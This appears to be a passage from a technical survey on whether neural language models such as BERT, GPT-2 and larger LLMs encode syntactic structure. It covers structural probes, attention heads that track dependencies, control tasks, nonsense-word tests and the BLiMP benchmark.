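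The finding extends beyond English. According to *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models*, a single linear probe on a multilingual version of BERT recovered tree distances in every language tested. Another comparison found that, in most languages, BERT and ELMo fit Universal Dependencies better than a related scheme, Surface-Syntactic Universal Dependencies.

### Larger language models

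Larger models do not necessarily yield better trees. Vigneaux and colleagues trained the same probe on five transformers with the same Penn Treebank sentences. BERT-base beat GPT-J by 3 points of UUAS, although GPT-J has six billion weights, more than 50 times as many. The polar probe also got its highest labelled score on BERT-large, the oldest and smallest of the three models above, although Diego-Simón and colleagues report that the polar structure becomes more precise in the newest models.

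A probable reason is that activations in GPT-style models draw only on the preceding words, whereas BERT's can draw on words on both sides. A lower UUAS in a GPT-style model may therefore reflect when information becomes available and be a poor measure of how well the model handles grammar.

The layer where the tree is clearest also varies. In BERT-base and GPT-2, the UUAS peaked inside the eighth of 12 layers. In ModernBERT, a recent successor to BERT, it peaked inside the fifteenth of 22, but in GPT-J it peaked after eight of 28. In *Probing LLMs for Syntactic Structure Beyond Universal Dependencies*, Chen and Chin (2026) trained probes on every layer of 13 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, with 1 to 27 billion weights. They warn against reporting only the best layer, because different effects can peak at different layers. For example, they measured how the type of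 an embedded clause changes the probe distance between a question word and that clause's subject. Finite clauses ("he ate") and infinitival clauses ("him to eat") had their largest effects at different layers in all 13 models.

### Sentences with the same structure in DeepSeek-V3

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, studied a much larger model, DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion weights. They averaged the vectors of sentences with the same structure instead of training a probe to predict trees. They assumed that averaging would cancel out differences in meaning and leave the shared structure.

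Acevedo and colleagues used other language models to write 2,098 English sentences of six to ten words from 96 templates. A template is a sequence of word classes, such as article, adjective, noun, past-tense verb, preposition, article, noun. They gave each sentence a twin with the same template and an unrelated meaning. For example, "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" has the twin "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To represent a sentence by one vector, they either joined the activations of its last six tokens end to end or averaged them.

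Their similarity measure is based on whether the originals and the twins have the same neighbours. If the traveler sentence is closest to some other original, the fox sentence should be close to that original's twin. The measure is 1 if the nearest neighbours always correspond and 0 if the two sets are unrelated. With joined activations, it stayed above 0.7 in every layer. Averaging the tokens removes much of the information about order and lowered the similarity, but it still stayed above 0.4 in every layer.

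They then removed the syntactic component. If X is a sentence's vector and S is the average for its template, the new vector is

X − (X·S / |S|²) S

This deletes the part of X that points along S. For example, if X = (3, 4) and S = (1, 0), it leaves (0, 4). The average S excludes the sentence itself. Removing S substantially cut the similarity between originals and twins. But for joined activations, removing the average of a randomly chosen template also had a strong effect in the middle layers, which Acevedo and colleagues could not explain.

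For comparison, they built a component for meaning by averaging a sentence's translations into six languages. They tested the effect of each removal on two tasks. In the first, a linear classifier had to identify the sentence's template. The second was to find the sentence's paraphrase, which counted as a success if it was among the three closest candidates. The table gives the result for the best layer:

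| Component removed | Template identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85% | 85% |
| Syntax | 10% | 90% |
| Syntax of another template | 81% | 85% |
| Meaning | 85% | 66% |
| Meaning of another sentence | 85% | 83% |

The drop from 85% to 10% is less surprising because removing the syntactic component makes a sentence's vector perpendicular to the average of its own template, so a classifier that compares sentences with template averages would miss the correct one. The paraphrase column is more informative. Paraphrases were no harder to find without the syntactic component, so the removal did not simply damage the vector. Two smaller models, Qwen2 7B and Gemma 3 12B, gave similar results. However, the separation is incomplete. On the similarity measure, removing the syntactic component also made paraphrases less alike, especially in the central layers. Together, the two components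 account for at most about 40% of the squared length of a sentence vector.

The study suggests that a very large model stores structure partly as a component that one can subtract, but it does not show that this component is a parse tree. Acevedo and colleagues did not alter the vectors while the model was writing, so they could not test whether it uses the component. They counted sentences as having the same structure if they had the same sequence of word classes, which a model could largely work out word by word. That would explain why the similarity is already high in the first layers, whereas structural probes do best in later ones. Sentences with the same sequence can also have different trees. In their example, "with a spoon" modifies "ate" in "I ate the mango with a spoon", whereas "in the plot" modifies "twist" in "I liked the twist in the plot". They checked samples by hand and found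 that each sequence usually had only one tree. To test whether the component reflects the tree or only the word classes, one could average the vectors of many sentences of each of these two types and see whether the averages differ by more than the choice of words would predict.

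## Attention heads that follow grammatical relations

Structural probes read a tree from vectors that a transformer has already computed. Attention weights show part of how it computes them. Each layer of a transformer has several attention heads, which have nothing to do with the head of a word in a dependency tree. For each word, an attention head divides a total weight of 1 among the words of the text, then adds up transformed versions of their vectors in those proportions:

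αᵢⱼ = exp(qᵢ · kⱼ) / Σₗ exp(qᵢ · kₗ)  and  oᵢ = Σⱼ αᵢⱼ vⱼ

Here αᵢⱼ is the weight that word i gives to word j, and oᵢ is the attention head's output for word i. Learned matrices produce the vectors q, k and v from the activations. A head that gives "chef" a weight of 0.9 when processing "was" seems to have picked out the verb's subject.

### Scoring a head against a relation

Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019), in *What Does BERT Look At?*, treated each of BERT-base's 144 attention heads as a rule that links a word to the other word it gives the most weight. To score a head on direct objects, for example, they counted how often this rule linked an object to its verb. They used Penn Treebank sentences with Stanford Dependencies and ignored the weight on BERT's start and end markers.

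A head can score well on this test without any grammar. One that always put its largest weight on the next word would link 51.7% of articles to the right noun. Clark and colleagues therefore compared the best head for each relation with the best fixed offset, such as "the next word" or "two words back":

| Relation | Best head | Best fixed offset |
|---|---|---|
| Article and noun | 94.3% | 51.7% |
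| Direct object and verb | 86.8% | 40.0% |
| Passive auxiliary and verb ("was eaten") | 82.5% | 40.5% |
| Preposition and its noun | 76.3% | 34.6% |
| Noun and noun in a compound | 70.4% | 70.2% |
| Preposition and the word it modifies | 66.7% | 61.8% |
| Subject and verb | 58.5% | 45.5% |
| All relations together | 34.5% | 26.3% |

The head for direct objects scores more than twice as high as any fixed offset. The head for compounds scores 70.4%, barely above the 70.2% from always choosing the next word. No single head covers the whole tree, since the best one finds the right link for only about a third of all words.

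Clark and colleagues then trained a probe to combine the attention weights of all the heads. It attached 61% of words correctly, or 77% when it could also adjust each head's influence based on the two words. A small network given only the words and the distance between them reached 58%, so using BERT's attention weights instead of distance raised accuracy by about 19 points.

Htut, Phang and colleagues (2019), in *Do Attention Heads in BERT Track Syntactic Dependencies?*, found the same specialized heads in BERT-large and RoBERTa. They also built a complete tree from each head's weights. The best of these trees were only slightly better than right-branching ones, even though they gave the procedure the correct root.

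### Paths of two or three links

In *Revealing Redundant Syntax in Large Language Models through Multi-Hop Dependency Paths*, Sashida, Kojima and colleagues (2026) asked whether heads also follow longer paths through the tree. In "He sat on the chair", Universal Dependencies attaches "chair" to "sat" and "on" to "chair", so "sat" and "on" are two links apart. The team collected paths of two or three links from the English Web Treebank and studied nine two-link paths closely.

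A head matches a link or path if the word at one end puts its largest attention weight on the word at the other, regardless of the link's direction. In GPT-2 XL, Llama 3 8B and Qwen3-8B, only the later word can attend to the earlier one. In BERT-large, each can attend to the other, so BERT has two chances to match and its scores are hard to compare with the other models' scores.

The table shows the best head's score for the three most frequent paths and the corresponding single links. The first number covers all word pairs, and the second excludes pairs of adjacent words.

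| Words joined | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3 8B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path: "sat", "on" | 71.1% / 56.6% | 69.5% / 48.8% | 62.6% / 56.3% |
| Link: "sat", "chair" | 40.5% / 40.7% | 31.1% / 31.4% | 26.6% / 26.2% |
| Path: "book", "of" (in "book of science") | 76.4% / 37.3% | 82.9% / 41.5% | 78.8% / 44.0% |
| Link: "book", "science" | 42.3% / 42.6% | 45.1% / 45.1% | 31.8% / 32.0% |
| Path: "apples", "and" (in "apples and oranges") | 45.6% / 37.4% | 51.9% / 36.1% | 48.5% / 31.9% |
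| Link: "apples", "oranges" | 39.1% / 39.1% | 47.9% / 47.8% | 45.6% / 45.6% |

Over all pairs, the path always beats the link. Sashida and colleagues say the main patterns persist without neighbouring words, but this holds only for the path between verb and preposition. The path to the conjunction falls behind its link in all three models, and the path from "book" to "of" falls behind in two.

They did not report a fixed-offset baseline for each relation, but their counts allow an estimate. Of the 6,883 pairs like "book" and "of", 5,861 are adjacent, so a head that always chose the previous word would score 85%, more than the best head in any of the three models. For pairs like "sat" and "on", the same rule would score only 48%, so the best heads for that relation capture something beyond adjacency.

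Whether attention heads follow a path of two links depends partly on the annotation scheme. Stanford Dependencies attaches "on" directly to "sat", so Clark and colleagues counted the same pair as a single link. Sashida and colleagues' result may show that these models fit this older treatment of prepositions better, rather than that they combine two links into one.

#### Flattening the selected heads

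Sashida and colleagues also tested whether the models depend on these heads. They ranked all heads by their score on the link between "sat" and "chair" and flattened the top 10%, which is 120 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL. A flattened head spreads its weight evenly over the words so far, except the first token, which keeps its original weight because GPT-style models often give it a disproportionate share. They did the same with the top heads for the path between "sat" and "on", and then with both sets together.

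One benchmark, BLiMP, consists of minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one small respect. The model should give the grammatical one a higher probability. The other, LAMBADA, asks for the last word of a passage and requires the wider context. Accuracy in GPT-2 XL fell by these amounts:

| Heads flattened | BLiMP | LAMBADA |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% for the link | 1.35 points | 4.70 points |
| Top 10% for the path | 4.81 points | 25.17 points |
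| Both sets | 7.11 points | 32.99 points |

All these drops were larger than when the same number of random heads were flattened. Most of the other pairs of links and paths gave similar results. The exceptions were loosely attached clauses, as in "Just go here, it's simply amazing", where flattening the chosen heads had no more effect than flattening random ones. In Llama 3 8B, the difference between chosen and random heads on LAMBADA was also smaller.

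Sashida and colleagues use "redundant syntax" to mean that a model has several partly overlapping routes to the same grammatical structure. Some heads score highly on both the link and the path, and others on only one. This is a weaker idea than backup, where one set of heads takes over when another fails. With full backup, flattening either set alone would do little harm. But flattening the path heads alone lowered the LAMBADA score by 25 points, and flattening both sets lowered it by only about 3 points more than the two separate drops combined.

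The experiment shows that the selected heads matter, but not that they matter because of grammar. Sashida and colleagues matched the random heads to the selected ones only in number. Flattening changes a head that concentrates on one word far more than a head that already spreads its weight, and a high score requires some concentration. Many of the path heads probably also favour the previous word, which is useful for much more than syntax. The drop was much larger on LAMBADA than on the grammar benchmark, which also suggests that the effect is not specific to grammar. A fairer control would use heads that concentrate just as strongly on nearby words but score poorly on the path.

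### How much a large weight conveys

An attention head multiplies each word's weight by a vector, so a word with a large weight can still contribute little if its vector is short. A word with a weight of 0.8 and a vector of length 0.1 contributes a vector of length 0.08, while a word with a weight of 0.2 and a vector of length 2 contributes five times as much. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) showed that BERT gives large weights to some short vectors. More than half of the attention in layers 6 to 10 goes to the marker that separates texts, but the marker's vectors are so short that it adds little. Clark and colleagues had already suspected that heads put weight on the marker when their usual function doesn't apply. In the head for direct objects, for example, words that aren't nouns mostly attend to the marker.

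This affects the dependency scores less than one might expect, because Kobayashi and colleagues found almost no correlation between the weight and the length of the vector for ordinary words. But the scoring ignores the markers, so a verb could count as a match with a weight of 0.03 even when a marker had 0.95. Clark and colleagues report that including the markers made little difference for most heads.

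Jain and Wallace (2019) raise a more general objection in *Attention is not Explanation*. They found that attention weights often didn't correlate with other measures of a word's importance, and that very different weights could produce the same prediction. Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that this conclusion depends on what counts as an explanation, and that the alternative weights did poorly on a further test. Clark and colleagues avoid the dispute because they wanted to know what BERT had learned. They consider a head that follows a grammatical relation an important finding even if a given prediction doesn't depend on it. That is reasonable, but it means giving up the claim that the network uses the tree.

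### Picking the best of hundreds of heads

The best of 1,200 heads will look better than it is, because the selection favours lucky ones. This effect depends on the number of examples. With about 9,000 examples, as for the link between "sat" and "chair", luck would add less than two points even if all 1,200 heads were equally good and erred independently, so it can't explain a gap of 30 points.

For rare relations, the best head's high score may be due to chance. Htut and colleagues report that the best head in BERT-large scored 48.1% on clauses that serve as subjects, compared with 25.9% for the positional baseline. All their percentages for this relation are multiples of 1/27, so there were probably only 27 examples. If each of the 384 heads had a true accuracy of 26%, the highest-scoring one would still be expected to score about 50%.

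Htut and colleagues also applied the same selection to a BERT with random weights. Its best head found 12.9% of direct objects, compared with 86.4% for the trained model and 40.5% for the positional baseline. Choosing the best head therefore can't by itself account for the heads that specialize in common relations.

The most direct remedy is to choose the heads on some sentences and score them on others. Limisiewicz, Rosa and Mareček (2020), in *Universal Dependencies According to BERT*, chose heads on parliamentary proceedings and tested them on a separate treebank. The best head for direct objects still scored 84.9%, against 39.2% for the positional baseline. For relations within a clause, ten annotated sentences were enough to choose heads that beat the baseline on average. In a multilingual BERT, the chosen heads beat the baseline in eight of nine languages but scored only 32.4% in Korean,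 where the baseline scored 41.8%.

### Heads that share the work

Limisiewicz and colleagues also found that one relation is often split across several heads. One head in BERT linked adjectives to nouns up to two words away, and another handled longer distances, as in "a stable, green economy". Averaging up to four heads raised the accuracy for subjects from 62.7% to 76.0%. For whole trees, the share of words correctly attached rose from 37.4% to 52.0%, compared with 35.5% for right-branching trees. The network can therefore track a relation quite well even when no single head scores high on it.

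Removal experiments can also understate a head's importance when other heads do the same job. In *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation*, Maka, Semerci and colleagues (2026) studied heads that link a translated pronoun to the original one. They set the weight of one such head to values from 0.01 to 0.99 without significantly changing how accurately the model chose pronouns. They suspect that other heads compensate. Disabling those heads at the same time would test this.

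Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, removed many heads at once from a translation model while continuing to train it. They called a head syntactic only if it beat the positional baseline by at least 10%. Removing 38 of the 48 heads that process the English sentence lowered the model's BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, by only 0.15 points from about 30. The heads with syntactic or positional functions were removed last, which suggests that these functions matter for translation. As the number of heads shrank, some positional heads also began to follow grammatical relations, so the model kept this function even when it lost a particular head that had performed it.

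Attention is also only part of the computation, since feed-forward blocks process each word's vector separately between the attention steps. *On the Emergence and Test-Time Use of Structural Information* (2026) reports that these blocks accounted for 65% of the measured effect on grammatical transformations, and attention for 35%. Several heads contributed to each transformation, and none was indispensable. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) found that agreement relies mainly on feed-forward units.

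Preventing such heads from forming at all also avoids the problem of substitutes. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained versions of BERT with a penalty on large attention weights between words that are linked in the dependency tree. In ordinary training, heads that follow grammatical relations appear abruptly, and accuracy on BLiMP rises soon afterwards. With the penalty, that rise did not occur. This is stronger evidence that the heads contribute to grammatical ability than a match between attention weights and dependency links, although the penalty also blocks information from words that are useful because they are nearby. An equal penalty on unrelated pairs at the same distances would separate the two explanations. Encouraging the heads throughout training improved word prediction early on but made the final model worse. Among ordinary BERT models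 that differed only in their random starting weights, those whose attention matched the tree more closely were not better at grammar.

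## Testing probes on nonsense words and controlled sentences

Anyone who knows that chefs cook and that people cook meals can link both nouns to the verb in "The chef cooked the meal" without using grammar. A probe could do the same if the activations contain that knowledge, or it could learn from its training sentences which words usually attach to which. Baselines like the untrained LSTM rule out some of these shortcuts, but not those that depend on what the network has learned about meaning. Researchers have therefore tested probes on random labels, nonsense sentences and sentences built to separate one difficulty from another.

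### How much a probe can memorise

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well a probe learns a task that has nothing to do with language. Their control tasks give every word in the vocabulary a random answer. For word classes, "chef" might count as an adverb in every sentence. For dependency links, each word randomly gets one of three rules: attach to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. ELMo cannot have learned these answers in training, so a probe that gets them right on new sentences must have recognised each word and memorised its answer.

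Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. These are the results for the first layer of ELMo:

| Task and probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word class, linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Word class, one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Dependency link, bilinear | 89.0% | 82.4% | 6.6 |
| Dependency link, one hidden layer | 92.3% | 93.0% | −0.7 |

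The last probe learned random links slightly better than real ones. The bilinear probe, which scores a possible link by multiplying features of the two words, also memorised a lot. Hewitt and Liang did not test the structural probe, but its distance formula contains a similar product, so it may have some of the same capacity to memorise.

A high control score shows that a probe can memorise, but doesn't show that it did so on the real task. The errors do suggest, however, that a powerful probe can add distinctions of its own. The probe with a hidden layer often labelled "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural proper noun, while the linear probe made this mistake less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the hidden layer combined separate signs of "plural" and "proper noun". Shrinking it from 1,000 units to 10 raised selectivity from 4.5 to 16.6 and lowered accuracy by only 0.1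 points.

Selectivity can also change how layers compare. A linear probe for word classes scored 97.2% on ELMo's first layer and 96.6% on its second, but selectivity was higher on the second, at 31.4 against 26.0. The first layer's small advantage in accuracy may exist only because individual words are easier to recognise there.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. It tested a probe that prompts the language model for the answer. The probe scored 74.5% on random word classes, which would make it the least selective in the comparison, but the study's other tests suggested the opposite. A control task has to match the shortcut a probe is likely to use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) probes activations from a model's step-by-step reasoning. It assigns random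 labels to positions in the reasoning instead of to words, because position was the obvious shortcut there.

### Information and ease of extraction

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the idea that a good probe should be weak. They define what the activations R reveal about a linguistic property T as the mutual information

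I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about the property before seeing the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe can only underestimate the difference between the two, and a better probe underestimates it less. By this definition, researchers should always use the most accurate probe they can train, however complex it is.

The definition also has the awkward consequence that, if no two sentences produce the same activations, the activations contain exactly as much information about the parse as the sentence does, whatever the network has learned. The network computes its activations from the sentence, so it cannot add information, and none is lost because the sentence can in principle be recovered from them. Pimentel and colleagues assumed that the activations are unique. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are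 Injective and Hence Invertible*, later proved this for transformer language models and found no two inputs with the same activations in billions of tests on six models.

Their proof also covers networks whose weights are still random, so an untrained transformer contains as much information about the parse as a trained one. Yet Arps and colleagues rebuilt constituency trees far more accurately from a trained BERT than from one with random weights. Training must have made the information easier for a simple probe to extract.

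Pimentel and colleagues accept this as a possible goal for probing but point out that "ease of extraction" needs a precise definition. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) measures it by the number of bits needed to transmit the correct labels to someone who already has the activations. A regular pattern takes few bits, while random labels take many because each word's label must be sent separately. The restriction to linear probes also makes more sense as a test of ease of extraction. Linear probes measure information poorly, but they can show whether the parse is in a form that later layers could read with a simple operation.

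Pimentel and colleagues also estimated how much information multilingual BERT adds to fastText, which gives each word one fixed vector regardless of context. For naming dependency relations in eleven languages, the gain was at most 12% of the total uncertainty about the relation. In English, the total was 4.48 bits. FastText left 1.00 bit unresolved and BERT left 0.45, so BERT removed more than half of the uncertainty that remained with fastText. The probe received both words of each link, so it only had to name the relation, not find the tree.

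### Jabberwocky sentences

A probe that never memorises individual words can still rely on their meaning. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". In test sentences from the English Web Treebank, they replaced nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs with pseudowords, which look like English words but have no meaning. Each pseudoword had the same grammatical form as the word it replaced. For example, the chef sentence could become "The blick who vops to the trelm is out of snarp". The parse tree stays the same, so a probe that extracts only syntax should do as well on the altered sentences as it does on the originals.

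They trained two probes on ordinary sentences, the structural probe and a perceptron probe that Hall Maudslay, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *A Tale of a Probe and a Parser*, had adapted from an older parsing method. Both learn the same kind of matrix B, but the perceptron probe has a different training loss:

(total predicted length of the correct links) − (total predicted length of the shortest tree)

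In the earlier example "She gave him books", the correct links had predicted lengths of 0.8, 1.1 and 1.5, which total 3.4. The shortest tree wrongly linked "him" to "books" and totalled 3.2, so the loss is 0.2. The loss falls to zero when the correct tree is the shortest, even if the individual distances are wrong.

This change alone raised multilingual BERT's UUAS for English by 11.1 points. The structural probe ranked the distances between words better in all nine languages tested. The network and the size of the probe stayed the same, so UUAS can't directly measure how much syntax a network contains.

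On the Jabberwocky sentences, the perceptron probe's UUAS fell by an average of 15.4 points across the large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. All three still beat the baselines, and BERT scored 20.4 points higher than fastText vectors combined with word positions.

The structural probe did worse. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell measured the correlation between its predicted distances and the true ones, and compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. The baseline's score is the same for both kinds of sentence:

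| Model | Lead over baseline, ordinary sentences | Lead over baseline, Jabberwocky |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.078 | 0.037 |
| RoBERTa | 0.074 | 0.017 |

GPT-2 scored lower than even a baseline that links each word to the next, with a correlation of 0.580 against 0.584. Simple baselines like this one do well partly because there are few possible trees when links have no direction or label. A five-word sentence has only 125 such trees, compared with over a billion when each link has a direction and one of 36 labels.

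Hall Maudslay and Cotterell conclude that the probes use meaning to predict syntax. They do not conclude that the models lack syntax, because probes trained on ordinary sentences may fail to find it in unusual ones. This caution is justified because pseudowords remove grammatical information as well as meaning. "Vops" could be a plural noun or a verb, and the network was not trained on sentences containing "vop" from which it could learn the difference. It has to infer the word class from context, and GPT-2 can use only the preceding words. The drop in probe performance therefore reflects both losses.

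### Nonsense made of real words

Arps and colleagues avoided this problem by replacing words with other real words. Each replacement came from elsewhere in the treebank, where it had the same word class, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. When they replaced a third of the words, "61 years old" became "5,400 years old". When they replaced two thirds, it became "9.76 beers state-owned". They trained linear probes on each version and rebuilt the constituency trees of new sentences altered in the same way. The table gives F1 scores, which here also count wrong phrase labels as errors:

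| Words replaced | RoBERTa | BERT | BERT with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.6 | 80.4 | 51.4 |
| One third | 77.8 | 74.0 | 46.1 |
| Two thirds | 72.8 | 69.6 | 44.7 |

RoBERTa's score fell by almost 10 points, but the random network's fell by almost 7, so RoBERTa's lead shrank only from 31 points to 28. Some of the loss may come from grammatical errors like "did rejected", which the replacements occasionally produced.

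Arps and colleagues trained a probe to identify the type of the smallest phrase containing two given words, such as a noun phrase or a verb phrase. They also ran a control task that gave each pair of words a random answer. The probe's selectivity on RoBERTa was 59.9 for the original sentences and still 56.2 with two thirds of the words replaced. These figures look far better than those of Hewitt and Liang, but the control task was also harder because there are many more pairs to memorise than words.

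Unlike the Jabberwocky probes, these probes could adapt to nonsense during training. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, trained dependency probes on ordinary sentences and tested them on nonsense made of real words. They replaced only content words and added rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" where necessary. Native speakers of German, English and French judged about 73 to 87% of the sentences they checked to be grammatical.

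The probes lost much less accuracy than they did in the Jabberwocky experiment. In English, the share of words attached to the correct head fell by 3.6 points for both RoBERTa and GPT-2. Across five languages, the share with both the correct head and the correct relation fell by 3 to 8 points for multilingual BERT and by 6 to 14 points for mGPT, a multilingual model that predicts the next word.

The drops of 3.6 and 15.4 points are not directly comparable, because the two experiments used different probes and model sizes. But the gap is large enough to suggest that much of the Jabberwocky drop came from unfamiliar words rather than the lack of a sensible meaning. Testing one probe on the same sentences with both kinds of replacement would settle this.

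### Distance, depth and competing nouns

Replacing words leaves the structure of a sentence unchanged. Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, varied the structure instead. They generated 80,000 sentences from a small vocabulary, using four patterns:

| Pattern | Example |
|---|---|
| Adverbs | The mouse quickly and silently moves |
| Prepositional phrases | The mouse by the cat beside the fox moves |
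| Centre embedding | The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves |
| Right branching | The cat believes that the fox expects that the mouse moves |

Adverbs separate the subject from the verb without adding another noun, while prepositional phrases separate them and add nouns. In right-branching sentences, each subject stays next to its verb as the tree gets deeper. Diego-Simón and colleagues trained structural and polar probes on ordinary English sentences, using layer 16 of Mistral 7B, Llama 2 7B and BERT-large. They then checked whether the predicted tree linked the subject to its verb.

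Accuracy fell by about 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1 once the subject and verb were three words apart with only adverbs between them. The polar probe's accuracy fell more slowly than the structural probe's, perhaps because it also has to learn the type of each link.

In natural text, the probes also did worse on links deeper in the tree, and at depth 10 they were no better than distances between the raw activations. But the distance between words in the sentence seems to matter more than depth. In centre-embedded sentences, the probes most reliably found the link between the innermost subject and verb, which are the deepest pair but also the closest together.

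#### Nouns that compete for the verb

The probes made errors even on sentences with a single prepositional phrase. In a sentence like "The mouse by the cat moves", the polar probe tended to link the verb to both "mouse" and "cat", and wrong parses outnumbered correct ones. A tree has a fixed number of links, so the extra link displaced a correct one, often the link between the preposition and its noun. The problem was somewhat milder in BERT, whose activations can also depend on later words.

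Nouns with the same number as the subject caused more errors than nouns with a different number. Agreement tests show the opposite pattern, because in those tests only a noun with a different number matches the wrong verb form. The probe must instead identify which noun the verb belongs to. The singular verb fits both nouns in "The mouse by the cat moves", but only one in "The mouse by the cats moves". The probe therefore seems to use number agreement as a clue. Consistent with this, it made more errors when the verb had the wrong form, as in "The keys to the cabinet is big".

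These failures don't show that the networks lose track of the subject. BERT, for example, did well on Goldberg's agreement test even with four attractors. The probe may have learned to favour nearby words, since links between neighbours dominate its training data. Diego-Simón and colleagues suggest this as one possible cause, along with the possibilities that the networks store syntax in a form that a linear map distorts or don't represent it fully. Training a probe on equal numbers of short and long links would show how much of the problem comes from the training data.

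#### Surprising words

Diego-Simón and colleagues found that links between surprising words were about as easy to find as links between expected ones. They measured predictability by surprisal, the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to a word after the preceding words.

This is compatible with the Jabberwocky results because a word that is surprising in context is still familiar. "Beers" is unexpected after "9.76", but a network has learned from other sentences that it is a plural noun, while it has learned nothing comparable about "vops". The small effect of surprisal therefore fits the small drop on nonsense made of real words. Across ordinary text, the probes also remained far more accurate than the raw activations or a baseline that uses only the distance between words.

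### Rebuilding activations from linguistic features

*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) reverses the direction of probing. Its encoding probe uses linear regression to reconstruct the network's activation for each word from a description of that word. For text models, the description consists of the word's fastText vector, which supplies lexical information, and syntactic features that include its word class, its relation to its head and its depth in the tree.

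They measure the error as unexplained variance, the squared error of the reconstruction divided by the total variance of the activations. They then remove one part of the description, fit the regression again and see how much the error grows. Suppose that the unexplained variance is 50% with both parts, 54% without syntax, 62% without the fastText vectors and 75% without either. Syntax then contributes 4 points that the fastText vectors can't replace, and the vectors contribute 12 points that syntax can't replace. Removing both costs 25 points, so the remaining 9 could come from either part, and the method credits them to neither. (These numbers are invented.)

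This deals with a common problem in ordinary probing. Many words nearly always belong to the same class, so a probe can find the nouns just by recognising the words. If syntax were only a by-product of word identity, removing the syntactic features would not increase the error. In BERT, removing them increased the error in every layer, although removing the fastText vectors increased it more.

Shen and colleagues present these results as curves across layers and give no overall percentage for syntax. They also warn against ranking the two parts, because a description with more numbers can explain more variance. The fastText vectors had 100 numbers per word. When they compressed these vectors in a test on a speech model, the vectors kept about 57% of their contribution with 25 numbers and about 29% with 10.

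Another difficulty is that the syntactic part also includes the word's position and the length of the sentence. BERT receives word positions as part of its input, so position alone could explain some of the contribution attributed to syntax. Some differences in meaning could also be counted as syntax. FastText has only one vector for "bank", for example, so if the syntactic features happen to distinguish a river bank from a savings bank in some sentences, that difference is counted as syntax.

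The features also don't identify each word's head, so the result concerns the grammatical properties of single words more than the links between them. One could test the links by adding the fastText vector of each word's head to the description and comparing the result with adding the vector of another word at the same distance.

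## Whether readable trees predict grammatical behaviour in 32 models

*Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* (Agarwal, Jian and colleagues, 2025) tested 32 models and found almost no relationship between a model's UUAS and its ability to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. This counts against treating a high UUAS as a sign that a model knows its grammar. The team included Christopher Manning, who had introduced the structural probe with John Hewitt in 2019.

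### Judging a sentence by its probability

The measure of grammatical skill was BLiMP, the benchmark of minimal pairs that Sashida and colleagues used to test the effect of flattening attention heads. Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues (2019), in *BLiMP*, wrote templates for 67 grammatical contrasts and had a program fill each template with words from a vocabulary of over 3,000 items. This gave 67 sets of 1,000 pairs. Some of the contrasts depend on how the words of the sentence connect, and others depend more on knowing a particular word:

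| Phenomenon | Acceptable | Unacceptable |
|---|---|---|
| Subject-verb agreement | These casseroles disgust Kayla. | These casseroles disgusts Kayla. |
| Anaphor agreement | Many girls insulted themselves. | Many girls insulted herself. |
| Filler-gap dependency | Brett knew what many waiters find. | Brett knew that many waiters find. |
| Argument structure | Rose wasn't disturbing Mark. | Rose wasn't boasting Mark. |
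| Irregular forms | Aaron broke the unicycle. | Aaron broken the unicycle. |

Nobody asks the model which sentence is correct. A GPT-style model gives each word a probability based on the words before it, and the logarithms of these probabilities add up to a score for the sentence:

log P(sentence) = Σᵢ log P(wᵢ | w₁ … wᵢ₋₁)

A model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher score. BERT-style models need a substitute score, computed by masking each word in turn and adding up the log probabilities of the masked words. Guessing would get 50% of pairs right. Individual people agreed with the labels 88.6% of the time, while GPT-2 scored 81.5% and a model that only counts sequences of up to five words scored 61.2%.

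A model can get a pair right without making the decision the pair is meant to test. Warstadt and colleagues give the example of "The cats are numerous" and "The cats is numerous". Suppose a model wrongly prefers "is" after "The cats", with a probability of 0.2 against 0.1 for "are". If "numerous" then has a probability of 0.01 after "are" and 0.001 after "is", the model gives "are numerous" a probability of 0.001 and "is numerous" 0.0002, so it still rates the grammatical sentence as more probable.

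### Three syntax probes and a control

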